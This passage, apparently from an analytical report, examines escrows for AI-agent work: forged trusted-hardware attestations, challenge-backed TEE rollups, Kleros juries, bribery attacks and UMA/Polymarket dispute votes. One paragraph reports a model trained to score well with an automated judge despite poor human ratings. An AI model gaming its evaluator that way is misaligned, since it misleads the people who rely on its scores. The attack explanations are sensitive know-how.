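A stolen key lets an attacker sign a quote for any program on any computer. Chuang and colleagues forged quotes that passed with Intel's highest trust rating, and they ran AI workloads without protection while passing Nvidia's attestation for its chips. On a test network, a forged quote also passed the checks of Automata, whose contracts verify quotes for many blockchain projects, according to *Physical integrity*. An escrow that relied only on those checks would have paid for work from an enclave that didn't exist.

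WireTap also demonstrated its attack against four blockchain networks: Phala, Secret, Crust and IntegriTEE. Phala replied that its newer products were safe because they did not use SGX. But those products include dstack, a tool for running software under TDX, and TEE.fail broke the protection of every application that relied on it. TEE.fail also worked against BuilderNet, a system for assembling Ethereum blocks. Flashbots, which helps run BuilderNet, pointed out that the researchers had attacked a laboratory copy, not the live system.

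Intel and AMD consider physical attacks out of scope for their chips' protections, and neither planned a fix for TEE.fail. Intel says it cannot fix the memory encryption on existing chips with an update.

Other attacks published in 2026 need no physical access. Tom's Hardware reports that Fabricked lets a malicious cloud host read and change the protected memory of AMD machines and forge attestations, with a success rate of 100%. *Mior* (2026) achieves much the same by redirecting the security processor's memory traffic to a device that the attacker controls. *SKYFALL* extracts data from inside AMD processors. All three target AMD's SEV-SNP, which A402's prototype used. With a forged attestation, a provider could register a fake enclave with A402, encrypt junk and collect the payment.

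Manufacturers can often fix software flaws with updates. Since a quote includes the version of the chip's internal software, a contract can reject quotes from machines that lack the latest fix. Someone would then have to keep the list of acceptable versions current, and an honest provider that updated late would not be paid.

The connection to an enclave can also be a weak point. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on diversion attacks, in which a client checks a genuine enclave but sends its data, such as sales records, to an attacker's machine instead. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented these attacks.

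### When the provider owns the machine

Trusted hardware chips were designed for cloud computing, where a customer rents a machine and wants protection from the cloud company's software. Their makers relied on guards and locks to keep attackers away from the hardware, so the chips were not built to resist an attacker who owns them. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* adds that an ordinary cloud customer has a contract and can sue. But when an escrow pays a stranger, that stranger may keep the server at home and profit from forging its quotes, the signed statements of what code it ran.

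Payment for ten junk deliverables at 100 USDC each would cover $1,000 of equipment, though not the server. The stolen key would keep working until somebody noticed and the manufacturer revoked it.

One remedy is to prove where the machine is. Oyster gets some of this from Nitro, because only AWS can issue a Nitro quote. But Nitro doesn't encrypt memory as Intel's and AMD's chips do, so its users have to trust AWS and its staff. Three other approaches are at an early stage:

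- Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement lets a data centre sign a statement that a particular machine belongs to it. The machine's identifier appears in each quote, so a contract could match the two. Intel has published the design, but *Physical integrity* says that the necessary tools had not yet been released.
- Data Center Execution Assurance, from Flashbots, combines the quote with evidence from a separate security chip in the data centre's server. Flashbots has a prototype on Google Cloud.
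- Under Proof of Cloud, a group of companies sends people to confirm that specific machines are in a particular data centre. This is hard to do for large numbers of machines, and contracts cannot yet look up the results.

Knowing a server's location doesn't help against software attacks if the provider rents the whole server and controls all the software on it. Intel's endorsement doesn't cover that software, but Flashbots' method can also check which operating system the server started.

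The essay found that every network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already restricted who could run a machine or began to do so. One reader asked whether its message was "TEE doesn't work, we should just trust GCE/Azure/AWS?", referring to the three largest cloud companies. The author replied that a secure data centre closes the specific gap the physical attacks exploit. That is reasonable, but an escrow that relies on enclaves then also has to decide which data centres to trust.

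Another defence is to run the job on several machines in different places and compare the results, as Verde does with its providers. But each machine then holds a copy of the client's sales records, which raises the risk of a leak.

### Optimistic TEE-Rollups: attestation backed by challenges

Chan and colleagues expect enclaves to fail sometimes, so they combine them with two other checks. The provider runs the model in an enclave and posts the answer with an attestation quote. The client can provisionally accept the answer in about half a second. During a challenge window that follows, anyone who gets a different answer can start a dispute. The two sides narrow the dispute first to one layer of the model and then to one operation, as in Truebit. The contract also requires a zero-knowledge proof for a small random share of the answers.

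If the provider steals the chip's key and forges a quote, the false answer can still lose a dispute. Let *G* be the gain from cheating, *L* the stake that the provider would lose and *P* the chance of getting caught. Cheating doesn't pay if

(1 − P)G < PL.

With ρ as the share of answers that need a proof and *f* as the chance that a challenger catches a fraud,

P = 1 − (1 − ρ)(1 − f).

Suppose cheating gains 100 USDC and 1% of answers need a proof. The stake must be more than 9,900 USDC if nobody else checks, but about 98 USDC is enough if challengers catch half of all frauds. The design therefore depends heavily on challengers. Chan and colleagues assume that at least one honest challenger is always watching, but the verifier's dilemma makes this doubtful.

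Challengers also need the prompt to run the model again, but in this design the client encrypts the prompt so that only the enclave can read it. Unless the client shares the prompt, nobody else can check the answer, so the client may be the only possible challenger for a private job.

The speed advantage also depends on when the escrow pays. If it pays on the quote alone, a client who later proves fraud can recover money only from the provider's stake. If it waits for the challenge window to close, the provider may wait about a week for payment. Chan and colleagues suggest accepting the quote alone for a one-cent query and requiring a zero-knowledge proof every time for a $1,000 trade. A 100 USDC job would fall between the two.

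The paper's performance figures come from simulated chips and appear too optimistic. It reports an average delay of 0.8 seconds and a cost of $0.07 per query when 1% of answers need a proof, but it also reports that a proof takes more than 1,200 seconds and costs about $45 to check. By the paper's own formulas, proving 1% of answers would add at least 12 seconds and about $0.45 to the average query. Newer proof systems are much faster, so a current version might come closer to the reported delay.

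### Running the test inside an enclave

Enclaves may be more useful for checking a deliverable than for producing it. The client could put its original table and the right answers for 50 random orders into an enclave on a machine that neither side controls. The provider would submit the dataset, and an agreed program would test it and sign a pass or a fail. The provider couldn't see which orders were in the sample, and the client couldn't read the dataset before paying. The contract would only have to check one signature, which would use an estimated 40,000 units of gas, compared with about 400 million to process a 10-megabyte file. As with any hidden test, the program should allow only one attempt.

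No such program exists for the report. An enclave could run a language model with secret weights as a judge, but the enclave's signature would show only that this judge gave this verdict, not whether the verdict is correct. A zero-knowledge proof of the verdict would have the same limit.

Chan and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to score well with an automated judge. The judge gave it 0.89, almost the same as the 0.91 it gave an honest model with 70 billion, but human reviewers gave the two models 0.52 and 0.88. The experiment is a good argument for attestation, since a working enclave would have revealed that the smaller model wrote the answers. But the honest larger model could also overlook the missing April orders, and the enclave would still produce a valid quote for its answer.

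## Kleros: paid juries for disputed deliverables

An enclave can show which model wrote a report, but not whether the report is good. Kleros, a court system on Ethereum, pays jurors to judge that. An escrow needs them only when the client and the provider disagree, since a satisfied client releases the payment itself.

### From complaint to verdict

Lesaege, George and Ast (2021), in *Kleros Long Paper v2.0.2*, describe the procedure. A dispute over the report in the 100 USDC job would go like this:

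1. Before the work starts, the escrow contract names Kleros as arbitrator, along with a court and a number of jurors. Kleros has a tree of courts, with specialised ones at the bottom and a General Court at the top.
2. The provider delivers the report, the client refuses to pay, and one of them opens a dispute. Both submit evidence, such as the brief, the report and their arguments.
3. People who want to be jurors have already staked PNK, Kleros's own token, in that court. The contract picks three votes' worth of jurors at random, in proportion to their stakes.
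4. Each juror reads the evidence and posts a hash of its vote combined with a secret random number. Nobody can work out the vote from the hash.
5. When voting closes, after three days in the paper's example, the jurors reveal their votes and secret numbers. The option with the most votes wins, and the escrow moves the money.
6. Anyone unhappy with the ruling can pay for an appeal to a jury of twice the size plus one. A jury of three leads to juries of 7, 15 and 31.

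The draw selects staked tokens rather than individual jurors. If six jurors stake 10,000 tokens between them and the case needs five votes, the contract picks five token numbers, and a juror who owns two of those tokens gets two votes. Sun and colleagues note that nobody therefore gains voting weight by splitting a stake among several identities.

Jurors can have options besides paying and refunding. In the paper's example, a dispute about a website, they can also give the developer another week. That would suit a client with a decent first draft, whereas ERC-8183 only allows approval or rejection. But similar options can split the vote. If two jurors choose seven more days, two choose eight and three choose a refund, the refund wins even though four of the seven wanted to allow more time.

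### Why jurors might converge on the truth

The contract pays jurors who voted for the final ruling, partly with money taken from those who didn't, because it has no way to check which verdict is right.

The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that people who cannot communicate can often coordinate by choosing whatever stands out. Schelling asked people where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if they could not arrange it beforehand. According to Lesaege and colleagues, the most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. Such an answer is called a focal point, or Schelling point.

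Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, applied this to questions of fact. For example, every holder of a token could vote in secret on whether it rained in Paris this morning. A contract would then add 10% to the holdings of those who voted with the majority and take 10% from everyone else. Each voter expects the others to answer truthfully, so each does best by answering truthfully too.

Focal points are less reliable than this suggests. The University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2026) gives Times Square at noon as the New York answer, so two strangers who had read different accounts would miss each other.

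Votes are also meant to be secret, but a juror can prove how it voted by showing someone its secret number. *Kleros Short Paper v1.0.7* (Lesaege, Ast and George, 2019) proposed that anyone who obtains this proof before voting closes should be able to take the juror's stake. The 2021 paper points out that jurors could still commit publicly to a vote in other ways, such as through a contract that destroys a deposit if they vote differently.

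### What three jurors earn

Each court sets its own fees and deposits. Schuh (2026), in *Accord*, a design for a similar court, uses an example with a fee of 5 USDC per juror. At that rate, three jurors cost 15 USDC, or 15% of the sum in dispute. Suppose each vote also puts 10 USDC worth of PNK at risk. The jurors who voted for the final ruling share the fees and the lost deposits equally:

| First jury's votes | Each juror who agreed with the final ruling | Each juror who disagreed |
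|---|---|---|
| All three agreed | +5 USDC | – |
| Two agreed | +12.50 USDC | −10 USDC |
| One agreed | +35 USDC | −10 USDC |
| None agreed | – | −10 USDC |

The last two rows require an appeal that overturns the first jury.

These payments have to make reading the evidence worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that a juror who reads it votes for the final ruling. The three jurors together gain 15 USDC unless all of them are wrong, in which case they lose 30. On average, each therefore earns

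5 × [1 − (1 − p)³] − 10 × (1 − p)³.

If *p* is 0.8, this comes to 4.88 USDC. A juror whose time cost 3 USDC nets 1.88 USDC. Reading is therefore more profitable than tossing a coin, which loses 0.70 USDC on average.

Reading the evidence may not pay in a court that usually favours the same side. Suppose providers win 86% of cases and jurors who read carefully agree with the final ruling 90% of the time. A juror who always votes for the provider without reading anything earns 4.32 USDC, while a careful juror keeps 1.99 USDC after the cost of its time. Reading would be the better choice only if the deposit exceeded about 63 USDC per vote.

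The fees also affect the client and the provider. Lesaege and colleagues suggest that both sides deposit the jury's fee and the winner get its deposit back. If each juror has an independent 80% chance of being right, a jury of three reaches the wrong verdict 10.4% of the time. If a job pays 100 USDC, honest work costs 80, junk costs nothing, and every job goes to a jury, honest work earns an average of 9.60 USDC before fees and junk earns 10.40, so the verdicts alone don't deter fraud. If the loser must also pay a 15 USDC fee, honest work earns an average of 8.04 and junk loses 3.04.

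### Guessing the majority

Jurors earn money by predicting the final ruling, which may be wrong. Suppose the agent overlooks the missing April orders and blames falling demand in its report. One juror notices, but expects the other two to approve the report because its arithmetic is correct. If the approval stood, that juror would lose 10 USDC for dissenting or earn 5 USDC for agreeing.

If a larger jury overturned the approval on appeal, the dissenter would collect 35 USDC and the other two jurors would lose their deposits. Lesaege and colleagues call this the "lone voice of reason" effect. With these payments, dissenting has the higher expected payoff if the juror thinks the chance of a reversal is above 25%. This encourages honesty only if the juror expects the client to appeal and the next jury to notice what the first one missed.

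In the Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Kleros*, Kleros responds to a related objection, that a focal point doesn't have to be true or fair. It argues that its jurors don't choose between arbitrary options, because each case comes with evidence and norms that make one option look fairer. This argument is more persuasive for a report with a detailed brief than for one that had to cover "what the data show". Lesaege and colleagues accept that honest jurors will sometimes lose money, but say the system works as long as those jurors make money overall across many cases.

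Larger juries are more accurate only if their members do better than chance and make different mistakes. Schuh calculates that if each juror is right 55% of the time, a jury of three is right 57% of the time and a jury of 31 is right 71%. If each juror is right less than half the time, a larger jury does worse. And if nearly everyone overlooks the missing orders, a larger jury will probably overlook them too.

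After enough appeals, a case also moves up to a more general court, where jurors may know less about the subject. Under the General Court's policy, jurors should uphold the earlier ruling if they lack the skills to judge the case and see no evidence of an attack. These late appeals therefore protect better against bribery than against honest mistakes.

### A bribe that need never be paid

In *The P + epsilon Attack*, Buterin (2015) explains an attack that Andrew Miller devised against this kind of voting. Suppose the report is bad and the provider wants the jury to approve it. Each juror earns *P* for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. The provider promises *P* + ε, where ε is a small extra amount, to every juror who votes "pay", but only if the majority votes "refund".

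| | You vote "refund" | You vote "pay" |
|---|---|---|
| Majority votes "refund" | P | P + ε (0 without the bribe) |
| Majority votes "pay" | 0 | P |

Voting "pay" is now the better choice for each juror, whatever the others do. If every juror reasons this way, the majority votes "pay" and the provider owes them nothing. The provider needs enough money to make the promise believable, for instance by locking it in a contract, but gets it all back if "pay" wins.

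The contract can't detect this. The Ethereum Foundation's *subjectivity exploitability tradeoff* (2015) compares a vote where attackers and bribed voters make up 20% of the total with one where they make up 80%. The votes cast can look identical in both cases.

Deposits make the attack harder. A juror in the example who votes against a unanimous pair gives up a 5 USDC fee and loses 10 USDC, so the attacker must promise more than 15 USDC. Buterin prefers a version by Paul Sztorc in which jurors risk more when the vote is close. The attacker then needs far more money to make the promise credible, though a successful attack still costs nothing.

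Appeals raise the price of a bribe further. If a juror expects the other two to take the bribe and an honest appeal jury to overturn them, voting "refund" would earn 35 USDC and voting "pay" would lose 10, so the promised bribe must exceed 45 USDC. The attacker must also win over the appeal jury. But Buterin warns that this kind of protection is fragile when rewards depend on later rounds, because jurors who expect a corrupt final round have reason to vote corruptly in all the earlier ones.

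Lesaege and colleagues also cite a defence from Buterin's post, in which jurors take the bribe only some of the time. Jurors as a group would do best if 51% voted honestly and 49% took the bribe, because the attack would fail and the attacker would have to pay. Buterin explains that this doesn't work because any individual juror does better by taking the bribe every time.

Kleros tested how people respond to such an attack in a pilot called Doges on Trial. Lesaege and colleagues say the attack is less viable when the money is divided separately for each round, which creates the large reward for a lone dissenter. Buterin points out that Bitcoin mining has the same weakness in theory but has survived, perhaps because enough miners are altruistic that an attacker can't be sure of winning.

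An ordinary bribe may be the more realistic threat to a small job. Bribing two jurors with just over 15 USDC each would decide the first round for about 30 USDC. Schuh calculates that a briber would have to buy 30 votes to keep a false verdict through three appeals, which would cost at least 450 USDC here. But this higher cost protects the client only if the client keeps appealing. The jurors' fees alone would be 35 USDC for the first appeal, 75 for the second and 155 for the third.

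Kleros lets outsiders fund appeals in return for a share of the losing side's stake. This should help when a verdict is plainly wrong. Lesaege and colleagues admit that some cases won't be clear-cut enough to attract funding for either side, and a dispute about a mediocre report could easily be one of them.

### Large holders in small courts

Instead of bribing jurors, an attacker can stake enough tokens to be drawn for several seats on a jury. Only tokens staked in a court count in its draw, so a court with few jurors is cheaper to dominate. By Schuh's figures, someone with 40% of the stake has a 35% chance of controlling a jury of three and a 13% chance of controlling a jury of 31. With 60% of the stake, those chances are 65% and 87%. Appeals within the same court draw larger juries, so they reduce the chance of control for an attacker with a large minority of the stake but increase it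 for one with a majority.

deepfivalue, in *The Kleros experiment has failed*, alleges that something like this has happened. According to the post, linked accounts with money in an insurance pool cast more than 51% of the votes in several rounds of one case and helped to reject a claim against that pool. The author was involved in the case and admits to being biased, so this is an accusation rather than an established fact. The post also reports that another claim succeeded after one of the accounts changed its vote in a later round.

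Drawing jurors by stake does not exclude people with a financial interest in the verdict. Lesaege and colleagues planned a separate court in which anyone could challenge a juror for breaking the rules. They also argue that moving an appeal to the General Court makes domination much harder, because more people stake there. Buying half of all PNK would drive up its price, and a corrupt verdict would then destroy much of its value.

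The last defence is a fork, a second version of Kleros that shuts out the attacker, similar to the new token that EIGEN holders can adopt. In 2021 Kleros had no formal procedure for this. Lesaege and colleagues proposed a final vote of all token holders, who would also state how much support a fork needed before they would join it. Kleros lists a better forking mechanism and courts that check jurors' identities among its research topics. Under the proposal, the original escrow would still follow the ruling on the main version, so a fork would not recover the client's 100 USDC.

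### Accord: one seat for each account

Accord, which Schuh described in October 2026, would bring this kind of jury to Solana, another blockchain. It keeps the hidden votes, the rewards for agreeing with the final ruling, and the growing juries, capped at 31 jurors. Anyone can create a court, and each court can use one token for stakes and another for fees, so jurors could earn USDC without the court needing a token like PNK.

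The main change to juror selection is that no account can have more than one vote on a jury:

1. The contract lists the jurors in a fixed order and gives each a range of numbers as long as its stake. If the first two stake 600 between them, the third stakes 150 and the fourth stakes 250, the third has the numbers from 600 to 749.
2. An outside service supplies a random number, with a proof that it didn't choose the number itself. The contract freezes the list at that moment.
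3. The contract uses the random number to derive another number for each seat. If a seat's number is 680, the third juror gets it.
4. If that juror already has a seat, the contract derives a new number and tries again. In Kleros, the juror would get a second vote.

Limiting each account to one seat may help attackers, even though it looks fairer. An attacker can divide a stake among 50 accounts and fill several seats, while an honest person who stakes the same amount through one account can get only one. Lesaege and colleagues let Kleros draw the same account more than once for this reason. A court can require each account to have a credential, such as proof of a professional qualification or of being a unique human, but this protection depends on how reliable the organisation issuing the credentials is.

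Accord also has no General Court and no fork. Schuh argues that giving each court its own staking token keeps a takeover of one court from damaging the others. If too few jurors reveal their votes, or the vote is tied, the contract draws a new jury. By default, after three failed attempts, it refunds the fees without a ruling, so the escrow would need its own rule for the 100 USDC.

The evidence for Accord so far comes from calculations and a simulation of 200,000 draws, not real disputes. In Schuh's worked example, a dispute over a 2,000 USDC freelance contract takes about four days and costs 15 USDC. That fee is less than 1% of the contract's value, but it would be 15% of the 100 USDC job.

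### Real cases and artificial jurors

Kleros has settled more than 1,000 disputes since 2019, according to Schuh, or roughly three a week. That shows the procedure works in practice, but it is little evidence of whether the verdicts are right. Neither Schuh nor Lesaege and colleagues report how often jurors agree with the final ruling, how often parties appeal or how disputes over freelance work have turned out. Kyriakides, Manolova and Zacharopoulos (2026), in *Decentralised Justice*, value Kleros for keeping human judgement in an automated process. They also warn of jurors who take part mainly to speculate, and of the difficulties a volatile cryptocurrency creates for users.

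Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, sends Kleros some customer complaints over small sums, including disputes about withdrawals and card charges. In Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, three people from Kleros describe giving 99 of these cases to language models, with the same rules as the human jurors. ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in 3 cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14, which was closer to the human result. A newer version of Claude disagreed with the older one in 11 cases, siding with the company in 10 of them.

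Neither model in this experiment served on a live jury, but human jurors could privately ask a chatbot how to vote. If most of them used the same one, its answer would become the focal point, and they would earn their fees by repeating it even if it was wrong. The results also suggest that a juror could do well by always siding with the company, since Claude Opus 4.7 sided with it in 86% of cases.

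No marketplace for AI agents appears to send its disputes to Kleros yet. One could, since Kleros (2026) reports that its newer escrow has accepted USDC since February. Abba Baba (2026), which runs an escrow for agents on a test network, argues that a 48-to-72-hour human review is useless to agents that make decisions in seconds. The company is promoting an automated alternative. So are the 27 companies behind Internet Court, a standard for disputes between agents (The Sociable, *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes*, 2026).

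### Days of voting for a few dollars

The delay matters less than Abba Baba suggests, because only disputed jobs go to a jury. If one job in a hundred ends in a dispute that costs 15 USDC, juries cost an average of 0.15 USDC per job, which is 0.15% of a 100 USDC job and 3% of a 5 USDC job. A provider with many small jobs could carry on with the others while it waited four days for one payment. Waiting is worse if the client needs the report tomorrow, or if the provider needs the payment to buy computing time for its next job.

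The harder problem is whether anyone would go to court over 5 USDC. A reply in the forum thread *Cryptoeconomics in Kleros* says that small claims can still work if both sides deposit the fees and the winner gets its money back, even when the fees exceed the sum in dispute. This is true for a provider that is nearly certain to win, but one that deposits 15 USDC to recover 5 comes out ahead on average only if it has more than a 75% chance of winning. With the same deposit, a 13% chance is enough for the 100 USDC job.

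A side that doesn't deposit its fee loses by default. A dishonest client could reject a 5 USDC report, deposit the 15 USDC fee and hope that the provider gives up. The client would lose the deposit if the provider fought and won, but the quality of a short report is uncertain enough that an honest provider might reasonably decide not to fight.

Cheaper juries would reduce this problem, and Lesaege and colleagues consider starting very small cases with a single juror. One juror at 5 USDC would still cost as much as the job. A 50-cent fee would be a tenth of the job's price, but a juror who wanted to earn 20 USDC an hour could spend only a minute and a half on the case.

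## UMA's token-holder votes and BNB Chain's agent escrow

UMA supplies smart contracts with facts from outside their blockchains. It accepts any answer that nobody disputes in time, because voting on every question would be slow. Developers call such a system an optimistic oracle. If someone disputes an answer, everyone who has staked UMA's token can vote on it, whereas Kleros draws a small jury for each dispute.

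In March 2026 BNB Chain, which runs several blockchains, announced an escrow for AI agents that would use UMA to settle disputes between clients and providers. BNB Chain has since replaced UMA's voters with a group of approved voters, but the escrow still treats work as approved if nobody disputes it. The best evidence of how an optimistic oracle works in practice comes from Polymarket, a site for betting on events, which has used UMA since 2022.

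### From a proposed answer to a vote

Polymarket's users buy shares in the possible answers to a question. Each share in the winning answer pays $1, and the others pay nothing. If "Yes" shares cost 12 cents, traders think there is roughly a 12% chance that the answer is yes. Someone then has to tell the contract what happened. Polymarket and UMA's *FAQs* describe the steps:

1. A proposer submits an answer with a bond, typically $750.
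2. A challenge window of two hours opens. If nobody objects, the answer becomes final, and the proposer gets back the bond plus a reward.
3. Anyone who disagrees can post an equal bond. The first dispute only starts a new round with a new proposal.
4. A second dispute sends the question to the token holders. They debate it for 24 to 48 hours, then have 24 hours to post hashes of their votes and another 24 to reveal them.
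5. An answer wins if holders of at least 65% of all staked tokens vote for it and at least 5 million tokens take part. Otherwise the question goes to another round of voting.
6. A proposer or disputer who turns out to be wrong loses the bond. A disputer who is right receives half of the proposer's bond.

Voters who choose a losing answer, or don't vote, lose 0.1% of their stake to those who chose the winning answer. As in Kleros, this rewards voters for agreeing with each other, in the hope that they will agree on the truth. Voters can also answer that a proposal came too early. For example, a proposal that names the winner of a match five minutes before the end is wrong under UMA's rules, even if that team goes on to win.

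The 65% rule applies to all staked tokens, including those that don't vote, so if 80% of them vote, about 81% of the votes have to agree. Holders of just over 35% of the stake can therefore block every answer by not voting or by voting differently. According to UMA's *DVM 2.0*, a guide to the voting system, a question can drop out after four rounds without a result.

Few questions reach this stage. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) reports that 558 of 140,582 events on Polymarket in October 2025 were disputed, or about 0.4%. The disputed events had a trading volume of $972 million, but traders on the losing side lost much less, because trading volume counts a share each time it changes hands.

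### Three disputed results

In March 2025, Polymarket traders disagreed about how to resolve a market worth about $7 million on whether Ukraine had accepted a minerals deal proposed by Donald Trump. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* reports that the two countries had not reached an agreement, and that Polymarket had posted a clarification saying so. "Yes" still won after a large holder of UMA tokens cast many votes for it. Polymarket admitted that the result contradicted its clarification but refused to refund anyone, on the grounds that "this wasn't a market failure".

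In a second market, with $16 million in volume, traders bet on whether the Trump administration would declassify UFO files in 2025. Token holders settled it as "Yes" on 10 December after two disputes. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces major credibility crisis after whales forced a “YES” UFO vote* found neither a declassification order from the White House nor the "consensus of credible reporting" that the rules called for. The only new release it found was a set of images on a Pentagon website, showing unexplained objects recorded in 2022.

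CryptoSlate also points to a large purchase about ten hours before the result, when one trader spent some $615,000 on "Yes" shares at 99.8 cents each, for a profit of about $1,230. The purchase may have been innocent, because voters reveal their votes during the last 24 hours, so by then anyone could probably see which side was winning. CryptoSlate gives no breakdown of the votes to support its claim that large holders forced the result.

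The third market's question was "MicroStrategy sells any Bitcoin by May 31, 2026?" The company, now called Strategy, owns a large amount of bitcoin. It sold 32 bitcoin for about $2.5 million between 26 and 31 May, but did not disclose the sale until 1 June, after the deadline. According to The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026), Polymarket told voters in a notice that confirmation after the deadline did not count.

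The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that 98.6% of the voting power supported "No". The market had a volume of more than $60 million. DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market* describes one trader who lost half a million dollars. Nobody disputed that the sale took place, and versions of the same market with deadlines at the end of June and December had already paid out on "Yes".

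### Corruption or ambiguous wording?

Traders blamed large token holders for these results, but the evidence of corruption varies. It is strongest for the minerals deal, because the vote contradicted both the reported facts and Polymarket's reading of the question. Even there, one holder casting many votes doesn't show that anyone paid for them, or that the holder had bet on "Yes". The UFO market's result is hard to defend, but a sincere voter might have decided that the Pentagon's images were enough.

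The Strategy vote can be explained without corruption. The question was unclear about whether the sale only had to happen by 31 May or also had to be publicly known by then. After Polymarket published its interpretation, even a voter who preferred "Yes" had a reason to vote "No", because every other voter could see the same notice and would probably follow it. Voters don't always follow Polymarket's notices, though, and they went against one on the minerals deal.

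Many other disputes have turned on the meaning of one word:

- "Suit": Wen and colleagues describe a market with a volume of over $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July 2025. He attended a summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, but without a tie. Token holders decided that this was not a suit.
- "Live": Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) covers a bet on whether Polymarket's US platform would go live in 2025. The company had opened it to a small group of testers.
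- "Permanent": Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, reports a dispute about whether an interim agreement with Iran counted as a permanent peace deal.

A better defence against bribery would not have settled any of these questions, because honest voters with nothing at stake would have argued about them too.

### Who votes

In May 2026 the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg each published an analysis of the blockchain's voting records. Osipovich and Kessler (2026), in *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes*, the Journal's article, counted more than 1,150 disputed bets since January. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, adds that this was already more than in the whole of 2025, and summarises the Journal's main findings:

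- In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power.
- At least 60% of active voters had links to Polymarket accounts.
- In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had money riding on the answer.

Outlook Money's *How nine crypto wallets influence billion dollar Polymarket disputes* reports similar figures from Bloomberg. Nine wallets cast about half of all votes on Polymarket questions over three years. In April 2026, votes settled 230 contracts with a combined trading volume of more than $1 billion, up from 79 contracts six months earlier.

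One person can own several wallets, in which case these figures understate how concentrated power is, but UMA's system also lets one wallet vote for many people who have pooled their tokens. A voter with a bet might still vote honestly, and a small holder's vote will rarely change the result.

Still, UMA's penalty does little to discourage a voter from supporting its own bet. Suppose a voter has staked 100,000 tokens worth $1 each and bet $50,000 on "Yes". If it votes "Yes" and "No" wins, the penalty is 100 tokens, or $100, which is trivial next to the bet. With only 0.5% of the 20 million staked tokens, this voter probably can't change the result, but one of the nine largest wallets might be able to.

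Concentration also affects voters who have no bets. A few large wallets together can block any answer, so the safest way for a small voter to avoid the penalty may be to guess how those wallets will vote. DeFi Rate similarly argues that in practice the system rewards following the largest bloc.

The number of disputes adds to this pressure. UMA originally set the penalty for missed votes so that it would roughly cancel out a year's staking rewards for a holder who never voted. But a holder who missed all 230 of April's votes would have lost about a fifth of its stake in that month, more than a typical year's rewards. To avoid these penalties, holders have to vote on almost eight questions a day, and copying someone else's answer is much quicker than studying the evidence for each.

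UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, told DL News that people with large bets on ambiguous markets are "generally treated with suspicion". Wen and colleagues report that he also rejected claims of manipulation in the dispute over Zelensky's suit. UMA.rocks, a group of voters, removed a prominent member known as Scout over allegations of market manipulation. Scout admitted to regularly voting on questions while holding bets on them, and told the Journal that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest".

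Scout has a point, since people who bet on a question have usually studied it, but that is a better reason to let them submit evidence than to let them vote. Vigna (2026) reports in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* that a July 2026 lawsuit alleged that Polymarket's way of settling bets is open to manipulation.

### The price of a false answer

UMA's main defence is that corrupting a vote would cost more than it could earn. According to its FAQs, an attacker would have to acquire 65% of all UMA tokens, which would then lose most of their value. But the voting rule requires only 65% of the staked tokens, and many holders may not stake theirs. UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ* gives the typical turnout before a 2023 upgrade as 18 to 20 million tokens.

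Suppose that holders have staked 20 million tokens and each is worth $1. The cost of control then depends on where the attacker gets its tokens:

1. If it takes over tokens that are already staked, it needs 65% of 20 million, which is 13 million tokens, or $13 million.
2. If it buys tokens that nobody has staked and stakes them, the total grows. It needs *x* million tokens such that *x*/(20 + *x*) = 0.65, which gives about 37 million tokens, or $37 million.
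3. It can sell the tokens afterwards, though only after a seven-day wait. If they lose half their value, the attack costs between $6.5 million and about $19 million.

The real cost would probably be higher, because buying so many tokens would push up their price. Even at these prices, attacking the $7 million minerals market would have been a poor investment for someone who had to buy the tokens. Attacking the Iran market, which had a volume of $345 million, might be worthwhile if enough traders had bet on the other side.

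The same tokens also decide every question open at the time, so an attacker could bet on all of them. At April's rate, a two-day voting round would cover about 15 questions with a combined trading volume of roughly $67 million.

Bribing existing voters could be much cheaper than buying tokens. If holders of 13 million tokens voted falsely and lost, their penalties would total only 13,000 tokens, or $13,000. They would also risk reducing the value of their remaining tokens, which UMA agrees is the real deterrent. But a voter with 0.5% of the stake could take the bribe knowing that its own vote will hardly affect the token's price.

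UMA assumes in principle that its token would fall to zero after a corrupt vote, but concedes that this is "probably not entirely true". Polymarket kept using UMA after the minerals vote, which is another reason for doubt. If customers stay after a verdict that looks corrupt, voters have less to fear from the next one. On 6 December 2026, EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* reported that another market had reached its final review after two disputes.

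### Restricting who can propose

UMA's main reform limits who can propose answers. In July 2025, *UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025) proposed a new contract that would give Polymarket more control over its questions while still sending disputes to UMA's voters. Token holders approved it on 6 August, according to The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*. Polymarket can now require proposers to be on a whitelist of approved addresses.

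The first list had 40 addresses, which had made 96% of the proposals in the previous three months. Polymarket Guide's *The Proposer Whitelist* reports that these addresses were right 99.7% of the time, compared with 85.8% for everyone else. In a typical 1,000 proposals from both groups combined, the approved addresses would have made about three mistakes and the others about six. Excluding the others should therefore have prevented about two-thirds of the mistakes.

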